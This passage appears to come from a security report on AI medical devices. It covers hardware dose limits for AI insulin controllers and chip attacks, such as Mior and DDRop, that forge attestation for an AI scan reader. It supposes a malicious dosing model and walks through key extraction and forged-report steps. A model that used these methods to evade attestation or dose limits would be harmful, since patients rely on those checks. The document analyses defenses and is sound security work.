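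The rules should still hold for an AI controller, because Pinisetty and colleagues treat the controller as a black box and their proof makes no assumption about how it chooses its commands. Nobody has measured how well the treatment works when an AI controller and an enforcer run together, including how often the enforcer would have to intervene.

An AI controller may also respond badly if its commands are changed without notification. In the 2017 design, the enforcer does not notify the controller when it changes a command. Suppose an insulin model commands 10 units per hour and the circuit allows only 4. If the dosing record stores the commanded amount, after an hour it will include 6 units that the patient never received. The model will count those units as active insulin and may withhold doses the patient needs. The circuit should therefore report how many steps the motor actually took,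 and the dosing record should use that figure.

A test would need to include both ordinary model errors and deliberate attacks that stay just inside the limits. The tests of the GlucOS clamp in software, which used virtual patients and a malicious model, could be a starting point.

### How IEC 62304 treats controls outside the software

IEC 62304 is the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. It sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause. Class A software can't lead to an unacceptable risk, Class B software could cause a non-serious injury, and Class C software could cause a serious injury or death. When choosing the class, the manufacturer has to assume that the software will fail.

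However, the manufacturer may first take into account risk controls "external to the software system." The original 2006 version allowed a hardware control to lower the class by one step. A 2015 amendment extended this to other external controls, including independent software and clinical procedures.

A hardware enforcer can therefore reduce the work needed for the AI model. Software that sets insulin doses without an outside limit would be in Class C, which requires a detailed design for every software unit. This is difficult to write for a neural network, whose behavior depends on thousands or millions of learned weights. If a circuit limits the dose so that a failure could cause at most a minor injury, the manufacturer can argue for Class B.

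The argument for a lower class depends on the limit the circuit enforces. In the earlier example, a malicious model delivers 3 extra units, and even that limited overdose can cause dangerously low glucose. A circuit that allowed it would not justify a lower class by itself.

An FPGA complicates the argument if regulators treat its configuration as software. IEC 62304 classifies software that implements a risk control according to the risk it controls. The dosing model might move to Class B, but the configuration that enforces the limit would then need to meet Class C requirements. This is still worthwhile, because a few hundred logic elements are much easier to document and verify than a neural network.

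### What the FDA's 2026 guidance says

The FDA treats programmable logic as software. The February 2026 guidance defines programmable logic as "hardware that has undefined function at the time of manufacture" and gives the FPGA as an example. A footnote describes the logic loaded into such hardware as "a type of software." An FPGA enforcer therefore falls within the guidance even if the device contains no other software.

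It may also bring the device under US law on "cyber devices," which requires manufacturers to plan for vulnerabilities and list the software components they use. That law covers devices that can connect to the internet, which the FDA takes to include those with a USB or serial port. An ASIC with fixed circuits does not fit the definition of programmable logic, but most devices that contain one would fall under the law anyway because of their other software.

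The guidance briefly recommends hardware controls in its sections on authentication and code integrity: "Hardware-based security solutions should be considered and employed when possible." The guidance is not binding, and these passages cover how to prove who sent a command and which software is installed, but not how to limit what a command may do.

For execution integrity, the FDA asks manufacturers to protect code from alteration "while it is being executed" and to check that it stays intact. Its example is host-based intrusion detection, software that looks for signs of an attack on the machine it runs on. This software depends on the operating system, so a manufacturer who follows only this example could still be exposed to the attack that a hardware enforcer is meant to withstand.

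The recommendations on resilience provide the strongest support for an enforcer. They include features that protect critical functions "even when the device has been partially compromised," such as process isolation, virtualization and hardware-backed trusted execution environments. A circuit in front of the actuator serves the same purpose, though it is not one of the listed examples.

The guidance also says that devices "should be capable of being updated in a secure and timely manner." An FPGA enforcer can meet this recommendation if the manufacturer provides a secure way to replace its configuration, though an attacker might try to misuse that process. A manufacturer using an ASIC can update the software around the enforcer but not the rule, and would have to explain to the FDA why the rule will remain safe for as long as the device is in use.

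## Side channels and faults caused by software on the host

An enforcer built as a circuit has no operating system beneath it, but the scan reader in the cloud runs on a host that the hospital does not trust. The reader's isolation, attestation and encrypted link to the GPU all rely on the chips working as their makers intended. An attacker who controls the host's software can try to undermine this without opening the server.

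Such attacks cause three kinds of failure. In a leak, the scan reader runs correctly, but the attacker learns some of its data through a side channel, an unintended source of information such as timing, power use or memory traffic. In a fault, the attacker disturbs the hardware while the program runs, so the program computes a wrong result even though its code is unaltered. In a start-up failure, the processor never finishes setting up its protection, and the scan reader runs without the isolation reported in its attestation.

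### How a leak becomes a forged report

An attacker who reads a scan harms the patient's privacy but does not change the diagnosis. Reading the scan reader's private signing key is much worse, because it lets the attacker forge a report on a laptop. The attacker writes "no hemorrhage," adds the approved model's hash, the hash of the patient's scan, the current time and the next counter value, and signs the result. The report passes all of the hospital's checks, and the attacker does not have to change any protected memory.

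The forged report still has to reach the hospital in place of the genuine one. The host carries the scan reader's traffic, so it can drop the genuine report, but it needs the encrypted connection's keys to insert the forged one. Those keys are in the same protected memory as the signing key, so a leak that exposes the signing key may well expose them too.

Creating a new signing key at every start limits how long a stolen key is useful, provided the hospital stops accepting the old one. It does not help against an attacker who can steal the new key too.

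### What Skyfall recovered

Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google disclosed Skyfall, a leak in AMD processors, in November 2026. It arises from a shortcut in the cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Each piece of data can be in one of several slots. To save time, the processor predicts the slot from a short hash of the address, called a micro-tag, and checks the full address afterward. Two addresses can share a micro-tag, so the prediction can be wrong. The processor may then briefly work with someone else's data, and the timing of its instructions can reveal that data.

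Earlier attacks of this type used micro-tags computed from virtual addresses, the ones that programs use. *SKYFALL* shows that the processor also computes micro-tags from physical and internal addresses. An attacker can therefore choose a virtual address whose micro-tag matches that of data they have no right to read.

The data also has to be in the cache. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that a hypervisor can deliberately make a confidential virtual machine fail to start. By then, the processor has cached part of the machine's saved state, and it leaves it there without the usual cleanup.

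The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key and the contents of a virtual machine's registers, which hold the values a processor is working on. To make the key easier to recover, they changed the virtual machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead use an existing technique to step through the virtual machine's execution until the key appears. Skyfall also exposed decrypted microcode (the processor's internal, updatable instructions) and memory reserved for low-level system management.

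With a disk key, an attacker could read stored scans. Skyfall alone does not let the attacker change a report. But a signing key also passes through registers when the scan reader signs, so the same method could plausibly recover it, although the researchers did not demonstrate this.

### Leaks that AMD leaves to programmers

AMD issued fixes for Skyfall, but it does not treat every side channel as a flaw in its product. SNPeek is a toolkit that measures what a malicious hypervisor can observe about a confidential virtual machine. AMD's *SNPeek* describes the toolkit's techniques as already known, documented and outside what SEV-SNP promises to prevent. AMD's *TDXRay* takes the same position on a tool that traces the memory accesses of Intel TDX virtual machines down to single cache lines.

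AMD recommends constant-time code, whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on secret values. This is sound advice for the few routines that handle keys, but it is much harder to apply to the whole scan reader, because software that unpacks a compressed image does different work for different images. Similarly, when a language model looks up each word in a table, the locations it reads can reveal the words. A careful developer might therefore protect the signing key and still leak information about the patient. Constant-time code would also not stop Skyfall, which reads the data directly.

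Attackers can also learn secrets from a processor's power use without a probe, because software can read the processor's built-in power meter. AMD describes an attack called PowerHooK that makes a virtual machine repeat the same steps until the meter's coarse readings reveal bytes of an encryption key. AMD regards this as a new way to exploit known weaknesses. The owner of an SEV-SNP virtual machine can and should require the meter to be off, because a scan reader does not need it.

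### Correct programs with wrong results

Plundervolt, published in December 2019, showed that host software could make an Intel processor miscalculate by lowering its voltage. With slightly too little voltage, the processor kept running but sometimes got a multiplication or an encryption step wrong. Murdock, Oswald and colleagues used these errors to recover keys from SGX enclaves on desktop and small-server chips. SGX's integrity tree could not detect the errors because it checks for changes to data in memory, and the errors arose inside the processor. The tree then protected the wrong value. Intel let computer makers lock the voltage control and added the state of the lock to SGX attestation.

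CacheWarp, a 2023 attack on AMD processors, let the host discard data that was still in the cache, so memory kept its earlier value. If the scan reader first sets a result to 0 for "no hemorrhage" and then changes it to 1, losing the second write restores the 0. The program then signs the 0, because signing comes last. The attack violates freshness without any device on the memory connection. According to The Hacker News (2026), CacheWarp also let attackers break into encrypted virtual machines and gain greater privileges inside them.

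Its successor, StackWarp, became public in January 2026. Many processor cores run two streams of instructions at once, and a host using one stream could shift the stack pointer of a virtual machine using the other. The stack pointer marks where a program keeps temporary data and the address it returns to when a function ends. The researchers used StackWarp to get past password checks, run code in the virtual machine's kernel and recover a 2,048-bit RSA private key from a single faulty signature.

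One faulty signature can reveal an RSA private key because software often computes the signature in two halves, one for each secret prime factor of a public number *N*. Take *N* = 77 = 11 × 7, with a public exponent of 7 and a message of 5. The correct signature is 26, since 26<sup>7</sup> leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 77. If a fault spoils only the half for the factor 7, the signature might come out as 48, and 48<sup>7</sup> leaves a remainder of 27. The difference between 27 and 5 is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77. Anyone who sees the faulty signature can therefore factor *N* and calculate the private key.

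The scan reader can guard against this by verifying each signature before sending it. The 48 faulty signatures would fail the check and never leave the protected memory, so an attacker could not use them to recover the key. However, an attacker who can run code in the kernel can read the key directly.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

Faults can also reach the model's weights. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) applied the Rowhammer attack to GPUs. An ordinary user's program flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU shared with another user. In their tests on image classifiers, one flipped bit could lower accuracy from about 80% to about 0.1%.

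The damage is so large because computers store a 16-bit weight as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Flipping the exponent's highest bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which overwhelms the other numbers in every calculation that uses it.

The model hash in the signed report would not reveal the flip, but a model that is almost always wrong should be easy to notice. The hospital could run a scan with a known answer every hour and stop the system if the model's answer changes. An attacker who could choose which bits to flip might cause a subtler error that this test would miss. The classifiers sorted everyday photographs, so the figures do not show how a medical model would behave.

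Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word of data. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit in a word and detects two, which was enough to stop the flips in *GPUHammer*. NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by advising customers to turn on error correction. On the A6000, this slows AI models by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory, which is a small loss for a scan reader. Three or more flips in one word can get past the correction, and researchers have done this in the main memory of older servers.

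A GPU in confidential mode is less exposed because the host cannot access its protected memory and a hospital can require exclusive use of the GPU. A hospital that runs its imaging model on a shared workstation has more reason to check the setting.

### Neighbors on a shared FPGA

Two users can share an FPGA, each using part of its circuitry. Even if no wires connect the two parts, they draw on the same power supply. When one circuit is busy, the voltage dips slightly and signals everywhere on the chip slow down. One user can therefore track the other's power use by building a circuit that measures its own delay. Zhao and Suh (2018) used such a sensor to recover an RSA key from another circuit on the same FPGA.

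A neighbor can also cause faults by switching many circuits at once, which lowers the voltage and makes other signals arrive too late. The evidence on AI models is mixed. Boutros and colleagues (2020) attacked an image classifier on a large Intel FPGA, using circuits that conventional checks of the configuration file would not flag. The classifier lost no accuracy as long as it ran at its rated speed. Rakin and colleagues (2021) had more success with an attack called Deep-Dup, which disturbed the transfer of weights into the FPGA rather than the arithmetic.

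The simplest defense is not to share an FPGA, and cloud companies generally rent out whole ones. If the manufacturer of a medical device puts the dose limit and an AI accelerator on one FPGA to save money, a malicious configuration in the accelerator's part could disturb the limit without touching its circuits. Putting the dose limit on its own small chip with its own power regulator avoids this.

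### A table that AMD's processors failed to protect

The most damaging recent attacks corrupt the reverse map table, in which an AMD processor records who owns each page of memory. The table also protects the pages that hold it, but only after it has been set up, so a separate security processor on the chip sets it up.

Schlüter and Shinde (2025), in *RMPocalypse*, found that the barriers around this set-up were incomplete. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a single eight-byte write was enough to corrupt the table. The researchers could then turn on debugging in a protected virtual machine, forge its attestation, restore an old saved state and insert their own code.

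Fabricked, disclosed in April 2026, changed where the security processor's own writes went and left that write path alone. The chip's parts communicate over an internal network called the Infinity Fabric, and a malicious host could misroute its traffic. The set-up writes never reached the table, so it stayed full of zeros and did not stop the hypervisor. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the host could then read and write the virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports.

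Mior, published in November 2026, sent the writes to memory on an attacker-controlled graphics card. The researchers, again from ETH Zurich, believe the security processor checks the values by reading them back, and the card could return what it had received. Start-up finished without an error, although part of the real table was still unset.

They ran two tests on an AMD EPYC 9135 server processor:

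- **Changing memory.** They turned on debugging in a virtual machine whose owner had forbidden it, then used the security processor's own debug commands to read and write its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts.
- **Forging attestation.** They copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose attestation reports then described the harmless software.

Both worked with ciphertext hiding turned on, an option that stops the hypervisor from reading memory even in encrypted form. Mior's thousand successes show that it is very reliable on the chip tested, but the researchers tested only one chip. They think AMD's two previous generations may also be affected.

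For the scan reader, the first test means that an attacker could read the CT, change "hemorrhage" to "no hemorrhage" before the program signs it, or copy the signing key. The second is arguably worse, because the hospital would release its keys to a virtual machine that the attacker wrote. That machine would create its own signing key backed by valid evidence, so its false reports would pass every check.

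Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, plus a suitable plug-in card. Most malware can't meet these requirements, but a cloud administrator could, and a server that runs imaging models probably already has a graphics card. AMD explicitly designed SEV-SNP not to trust the BIOS, so SEV-SNP is supposed to prevent this attack.

A related attack, XCA's *Staleus* (2026), requires only control of the hypervisor and succeeded every time on the two processors tested. It makes the security processor ignore newer data in the main processor's caches, so the two read different versions of the same memory. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) makes the security processor write values the attacker chooses. Fixing one of these flaws has not removed the others, which suggests that the weakness is in how much of the chip's internal routing the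 host is allowed to configure.

### Low scores and late fixes

The table compares what the attacks could do to a scan report. "Certify" means giving a false report a valid signature.

| Attack | Read a scan | Change a result | Certify a false report | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyfall | Yes | No | Only with a stolen key | Microcode dated August 12, 2026; platform firmware planned for November |
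| Plundervolt | Yes, with stolen keys | Yes | Yes | Voltage lock, December 2019 |
| CacheWarp | Yes | Yes | Yes | Microcode, November 2023 |
| StackWarp | Yes | Yes | Yes | Microcode, July and October 2025 |
| GPUHammer | No | Yes | Yes | Advice to use error correction, July 2025 |
| RMPocalypse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Security bulletin, October 13, 2025 |
| Fabricked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Firmware for affected Zen 5 chips |
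| Mior | Yes | Yes | Yes | SEV firmware dated August 12, 2026; platform firmware planned for December |

The official severity ratings are modest. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives Fabricked 5.9 out of 10, and SecurityWeek's *Endpoint Security* reports that AMD rated StackWarp low. One reason is that the scoring system lowers the score when an attack requires administrator rights. An administrator can already read everything on an ordinary server, but a confidential server is meant to keep the administrator out. A hospital that installs patches in order of score would install these last.

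Choosing Intel instead does not remove the problem. Staleus does not affect TDX, which has no separate security processor of this kind. But *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, among more than 200 vulnerabilities that the two companies disclosed in November. Some of those vulnerabilities still have no fix.

### How attestation rejects old firmware

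An attestation report includes version numbers for the processor's microcode and security firmware. The hospital's verifier can set a minimum for each and refuse a server if any number is too low:

accept only if *v*ᵢ ≥ *m*ᵢ for every component *i*

- *v*ᵢ is the version that the server reports.
- *m*ᵢ is the lowest version that the hospital allows.

Chip makers publish the minimum microcode values. For StackWarp, AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists a hexadecimal value of at least 4E for one version of its Turin server processors and 51 for another. A server with the first version that reports 4D, one below the minimum, is still vulnerable, so the verifier should withhold the keys.

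A malicious host might claim to run a newer firmware version than it has. AMD makes this difficult by deriving the attestation key from both the version numbers and a secret in the chip, so old firmware cannot produce the key for a newer version. Mior can falsify the measurement of a virtual machine, but it should not be able to pass off unpatched firmware as patched. The version check is therefore useful even when the measurement can't be trusted, as long as the hospital raises the minimum versions it accepts. If it leaves them at last year's values, an attacker can keep a server on old firmware and its reports will still pass.

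Some repairs do not appear in those numbers. In November 2026, Google Cloud warned customers with AMD Turin machines that three side-channel flaws could leak data between programs inside a virtual machine. *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that customers must patch the operating system themselves and then stop and restart the machine. The verifier can detect this patch only through the measurement, so the hospital has to add the patched operating system to its approved list and remove the old one.

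### Patching a server that reads urgent scans

A firmware fix goes through several steps before it takes effect at a hospital. The firmware dates in AMD (2026), a bulletin on AMD's server processors, are when AMD delivered each fix to server makers. Server makers then have to build a BIOS update, and the cloud company or hospital has to test it and restart the server. Hospitals are often slow at this last step because the scan reader runs day and night and its manufacturer may want to test it with the updated BIOS first.

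Suppose the server maker takes 45 days and the hospital another 90. If the hospital raises its minimum version on the day AMD releases the fix, its verifier blocks the scan reader for 135 days. If it waits until every server is ready, it accepts vulnerable servers for the same 135 days, possibly long after the researchers have published the attack.

Updating the servers in groups shortens both periods. If three of ten servers can handle the urgent scans, the hospital can patch those first, send all protected work to them and raise the minimum immediately. The other seven do no protected work until they meet the new minimum. A hospital that rents its servers can't schedule the updates, but it can put a deadline in the contract and use attestation to check that the cloud company meets it.

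Updating the firmware does not protect keys that an attacker has already copied. If an attacker may have used Skyfall or Mior before the update, the hospital also has to replace the disk and model keys it released to the unpatched servers and stop accepting reports signed with those servers' old signing keys.

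## Attacks that need physical access

Firmware updates cannot stop an attacker who can open the machine, and many people have the chance to open machines used in health care. Bedside equipment stands in open wards, where visitors and contractors walk past it. Pumps go home with patients, who may later sell them or throw them away. Cloud servers are kept behind locked doors, but the cloud provider's technicians open the servers to replace parts.

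Someone standing next to a patient can cause harm in easier ways than attacking a chip, for example by pressing the pump's buttons. Attacks on the electronics matter mainly because they can take effect after the attacker has left, or reveal a key or flaw usable against many other devices.

### What an opened insulin pump revealed

*Hacking for Fun and Glucose*, by Bellon, Snoeren and Stefan of UC San Diego, describes taking apart a Tandem t:slim X2, a pump that can adjust insulin automatically using a glucose sensor. The researchers first intercepted an official firmware update, but the eight files they captured were encrypted.

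When they opened the case, they found a ribbon cable for debugging, which the manufacturer had neither removed nor disabled before selling the pump. They used it to read the firmware of two chips, one that handles Bluetooth and one that appears to run the main insulin logic. Encryption had protected the firmware while it was being sent to the pump, but not once it was inside.

The firmware contained text from a hidden menu that seemed able to rewrite the memory of the pump's chips, but the researchers could not open the menu. They also could not read the chip that they think may control the motor, or a separate memory chip that may hold cryptographic keys. They examined the firmware without running it, did not report changing a dose, and call the work incomplete.

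Even so, an attacker who has the firmware can search it for bugs at leisure. The attacker might then exploit a bug in the Bluetooth code by radio on every pump with the same firmware. Likewise, if all pumps of one model use the same key to authenticate commands, an attacker can extract it from a discarded pump and command the rest. Giving each pump its own key limits the damage to the pump that the attacker opened. Following the FDA's advice to disable or restrict test ports would have closed the route that Bellon and colleagues used.

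### WireTap and Battering RAM

A server's memory modules plug into sockets, so an attacker can insert an interposer, a device placed between a processor and its memory to observe or interfere with the traffic. Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, used this approach in 2020 to learn which addresses an enclave was reading. Estimates from that time put the equipment at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, who created TEE.fail, consider that figure far too high, and the four newer attacks support them:

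| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Weakness it exploits | Reported cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Watches | Repeated data looks the same when encrypted | About $1,000 | Stole a key that signs SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Interferes | No integrity or freshness against hardware attacks | Under $50 | Read and changed SGX memory; also compromised SEV-SNP |
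| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Watches | Repeated data looks the same when encrypted | Under $1,000 | Stole keys that let it forge SGX and TDX attestations |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Interferes | No freshness | $159 in parts | Read a TDX machine's memory and forged a measurement |

DDR4 is an older generation of server memory, and DDR5 is the current one.

WireTap exploits the repeated patterns in AES-XTS encryption. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built a dictionary of these patterns and used it to extract the key that signs SGX attestations (Keysight, 2025). With that key, they could forge attestations indistinguishable from those of a genuine enclave.

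Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same memory location. Intel's firmware searches for such duplicates at start-up, but the interposer creates none until the search is over. A switch then activates the attack, according to the researchers' website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). The attacker can now save an encrypted line of memory and put it back later. All SGX enclaves on a server share an encryption key, so a line saved from the scan reader's enclave would also decrypt inside an attacker's enclave that later occupies the same address.

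### How TEE.fail recovers a key by watching

TEE.fail, which became public on October 28, 2025, extended WireTap's approach to DDR5 and to confidential virtual machines. It requires control of the host's operating system as well as physical access. The equipment could monitor only one of the server's memory channels, so Chuang and colleagues changed the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. The attack works on fully updated machines, including those with Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable or Xeon 6 processors, or AMD's Zen 5 server processors.

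The target is a secret number that the signing software uses only once. In the common type of signature that TEE.fail attacked, one part of the signature is:

*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

- *d* is the private key.
- *k* is the secret number, which is new for each signature.
- *h* is the hash of the message.
- *r* is the other part of the signature, which anyone can see.

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed prime number *n*. Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

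*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*

To save time, signing software processes *k* a few bits at a time and looks up a precomputed value for each group. Suppose it takes two bits at a time, and the attacker's dictionary shows that the values for 0, 1, 2 and 3 encrypt to 5c, 91, e0 and 3b. The interposer records e0, 5c and 3b. The groups are therefore 2, 0 and 3, or 10 00 11 in binary, which makes *k* 35. If *n* is 43, *h* is 7, *r* is 5 and *s* is 9, then 9 × 35 − 7 = 308, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 43. The private key is 10, because 5 × 10 = 50 leaves the same remainder.

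The numbers used in practice are far longer, but Chuang and colleagues needed only one signature to recover an Intel attestation key. They also extracted signing keys from an SEV-SNP virtual machine with ciphertext hiding turned on. The virtual machine's signing software used constant-time code, but this does not stop an attacker from recognizing a repeated value. The same attack would expose the scan reader's signing key.

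### Unprotected GPU work that passes as protected

The stolen Intel key can certify attestation reports for any computer, including one with no TEE. Chuang and colleagues used it to defeat NVIDIA's confidential mode without breaking the GPU's security. Against the scan reader, the attack would go roughly like this:

1. The attacker extracts the key from one TDX server.
2. They run an altered scan reader on an ordinary server with an ordinary GPU, and use the stolen key to forge a TDX report that contains the approved measurement.
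3. When the hospital also asks for a GPU report, they obtain a genuine one from a different computer whose GPU is in confidential mode.
4. Both reports pass, so the hospital sends its scans and keys to the unprotected server.

The GPU report in step 3 is accurate, but it describes a GPU that never handles the scan. The attacker wrote the software that should have checked this. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on two applications, one for running programming notebooks and one for using a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

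### DDRop and the false measurement

DDR5's new command format blocks the address trick that Battering RAM used. DDRop instead discards selected memory writes, so the processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first active interposer attack on DDR5. It was also the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

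The attacker needs one brief visit to install the interposer, plus control of the hypervisor and BIOS. After the visit, the attack runs entirely through software. De Meulemeester and colleagues used it to give a rogue virtual machine a trusted identity:

1. The attacker starts a virtual machine that contains, for example, an altered scan reader. The TDX module measures it correctly.
2. The hypervisor asks the module to add a page to the machine's secure page tables. The module tries to clear the page by writing empty entries.
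3. The interposer drops those writes. Data that the attacker prepared earlier stays in the page and decrypts into working entries.
4. Through these entries, the rogue machine reaches its own control data and replaces its measurement with that of the approved scan reader.
5. The hospital requests an attestation, and the module signs a report that contains the false measurement.

The chip, its key and its firmware are all genuine, so the chip would pass both the hospital's minimum-version check and a check against a list of approved chips.

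De Meulemeester and colleagues also switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its readable memory and restored the original data, so that its attestation looked normal. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, so at least one of five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. This attack works only in TDX's default mode, logical integrity. The optional cryptographic mode blocks it, so that mode is worth enabling to protect the genuine scan reader. However, a rogue machine can still forge its own measurement in that mode, so an attacker could substitute a false reader. On SEV-SNP, DDRop can make protected machines use old data, but the forged attestation applies only to TDX.

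### Why Intel and AMD call these attacks out of scope

Intel (2025) decided not to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM, so a hospital that tracks vulnerabilities by CVE number may never see either on its list. Intel's position is that AES-XTS memory encryption was never meant to provide integrity or replay protection against physical attackers, as its engineers had written in 2021. TEE.fail did not change that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also rules out any mitigation, because SEV-SNP's published threat model excludes physical attacks.

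Intel suggests that cryptographic integrity can help against attacks like Battering RAM. But it lists the feature for fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, while Battering RAM targeted third-generation servers with DDR4 memory. A hospital with one of those older servers would have to replace it to get the feature, and the new server's DDR5 memory would block the original attack anyway.

The researchers reply that people use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator. Chuang and colleagues see a gap between this use and the design of TEEs, which leaves physical security to the data center. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is supposed to protect data "even from the cloud provider," whose staff can open the server.

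Intel and AMD are right that they documented the exclusion in advance, but the researchers have the better case about what customers would expect, because the Confidential Computing Consortium lists monitoring the connection to memory among the attacks that a TEE should resist. A hospital can reasonably conclude that TDX and SEV-SNP reduce the number of people it has to trust at the cloud company, but that it still has to trust technicians with access to the servers.

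TEE.fail is unlikely to be fixed quickly. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that software defenses would probably be expensive. It also reports no known use of the attack outside research.

### Power, voltage and light on small chips

A pump's microcontroller usually keeps its working memory on the chip, so an attacker has no memory connection to watch. The attacker can instead measure the chip's power use, which depends slightly on the bits it is processing. Recording the power use during many encryption operations lets the attacker test guesses about one byte of the key at a time. A 256-bit key has 32 bytes with 256 possible values each, so this takes about 8,192 guesses instead of 2<sup>256</sup>.

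The same method works on the key that protects an FPGA's configuration file. Control Paths' *FPGA Security Features* (2025) reports that newer families, such as AMD's Spartan UltraScale+ and Microchip's PolarFire, include countermeasures concentrated on critical parts such as the encryption circuit. A developer who adds their own signing circuit to the FPGA would have to protect it separately.

In a voltage fault attack, the attacker briefly lowers the chip's supply voltage, which may make the processor skip an instruction. The skipped instruction could be the one in a dose check that lowers 10 units per hour to 7, or the one that stops start-up when a signature is invalid. Many chips have sensors that detect unusual voltages and respond, for example by erasing their keys.

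Chypnosis, published in 2025, gets around such sensors. Mitard, Monfared and colleagues lowered an FPGA's voltage so quickly that the circuit froze before it could respond. The stored bits survived, and the researchers could then read them from the frozen chip. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-54520* (2025) rates the problem 8.6 out of 10 and lists AMD's Artix and Kintex 7-Series FPGAs as affected. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* lists a dozen other product lines, most of them newer, that the company was still investigating. Chypnosis received a CVE, unlike the memory-bus attacks on SGX, so companies do not treat physical access consistently.

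Attackers can also use light to read or disturb a chip. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* describes an attack that probes the back of an FPGA with specialized laboratory equipment and threatens the secrecy of its configuration. Lasers can also cause faults, at costs that differed widely between two attacks on the Raspberry Pi RP2350, a microcontroller with TrustZone and secure boot. In one of them, described in *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget*, courk (2025) used a home-built laser system to bypass secure boot with a single fault.

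Raspberry Pi later released a revised chip, and Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes an attack on it. The researchers permanently disabled debugging access to TrustZone's secure world, then restored it with laser pulses and recovered a stored secret. The laboratory equipment cost about $250,000, and preparing the chip was destructive. An attacker would therefore be more likely to use this method on a spare pump, to extract a secret that other pumps share, than on a pump they had to return unnoticed.

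### Defenses and their costs

**Freshness checks** address the weakness that Battering RAM and DDRop exploit. The original SGX had them, but they used too much memory and time on large servers. They may be more practical in a smaller system. AMD presented Versal Premium Gen 2, a chip that combines processors with FPGA circuits, at the Hot Chips conference in 2026. According to ServeTheHome, the chip's memory protection includes counters that block replay. A counter that changes the encryption at each write would also make the dictionaries used in WireTap and TEE.fail useless.

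**Memory inside the chip package** leaves no socket for an interposer. AMD claims its version also takes up about 60% less area. HotHardware's *New AMD Versal SoCs Deliver Big Bandwidth Wins Via On-Package LPDDR5X* reports that samples of these chips are due at the end of 2026. The package makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* warns that someone who takes apart certain FPGA packages can read the unencrypted configuration as it passes between the pieces of silicon inside.

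**Tamper-responsive packaging** detects an intrusion and reacts to it, whereas a seal only reveals it later. AMD's Versal TR, announced in November 2026, has a second piece of silicon, containing sensors, bonded over the back of the chip. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the chip will not start if someone damages or removes this layer. The layer should make optical probing from the back much harder, but the claims come from AMD and have not yet been independently tested. According to PurePC's *AMD Versal TR to adaptacyjne układy SoC z dodatkową strukturą krzemową* (2026), samples are due in 2027 and production in 2028.

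Refusing to start after detecting tampering is a better response for a military radio than for an insulin pump. If a patient drops the pump and the impact triggers the tamper sensor, the patient loses their insulin supply. A safer response would be to erase the keys for remote commands and updates, sound an alarm, and keep delivering background insulin under the fixed limit.

**Location checks and lists of approved chips** make stolen attestation keys less useful. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adding both, and Intel suggests that platform owners identify which platform certificates they hold. Neither location checks nor chip lists help against a technician who attacks an approved server in the approved building. Checking location remotely is less mature than checking a chip's identity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*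 (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still treats attacks on location verification as a subject for research.

**Restricted access** means locked racks, cameras, two people at every repair and an inspection afterward. No source gives a price, but most data centers already have some of these controls. TEE.fail's bulky equipment and slowed memory would be fairly easy to notice. DDRop is a small board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install, so an inspector would have to open the server and look at the memory sockets to find it. A hospital that rents servers can ask for inspections in the contract but can't easily confirm that they happen.

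The same controls are hard to apply on a ward. A hospital can lock bedside equipment to its stand and cover the ports, but nurses still need to reach it quickly. The hospital can do even less about a pump in a patient's home, where the best protection is to ensure that no secret stored in one pump works on another.

### The same attacker and a simple hardware enforcer

An attacker using these methods has much less to steal from the insulin pump circuit in the earlier example, which requires at least 45 seconds between motor steps. The circuit has no external memory and signs nothing, and learning its rule does not let an attacker change it. However, an attacker who opens the case can bypass the circuit.

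| What the attacker does | Scan reader in a confidential virtual machine | Pump with a simple enforcer |
|---|---|---|
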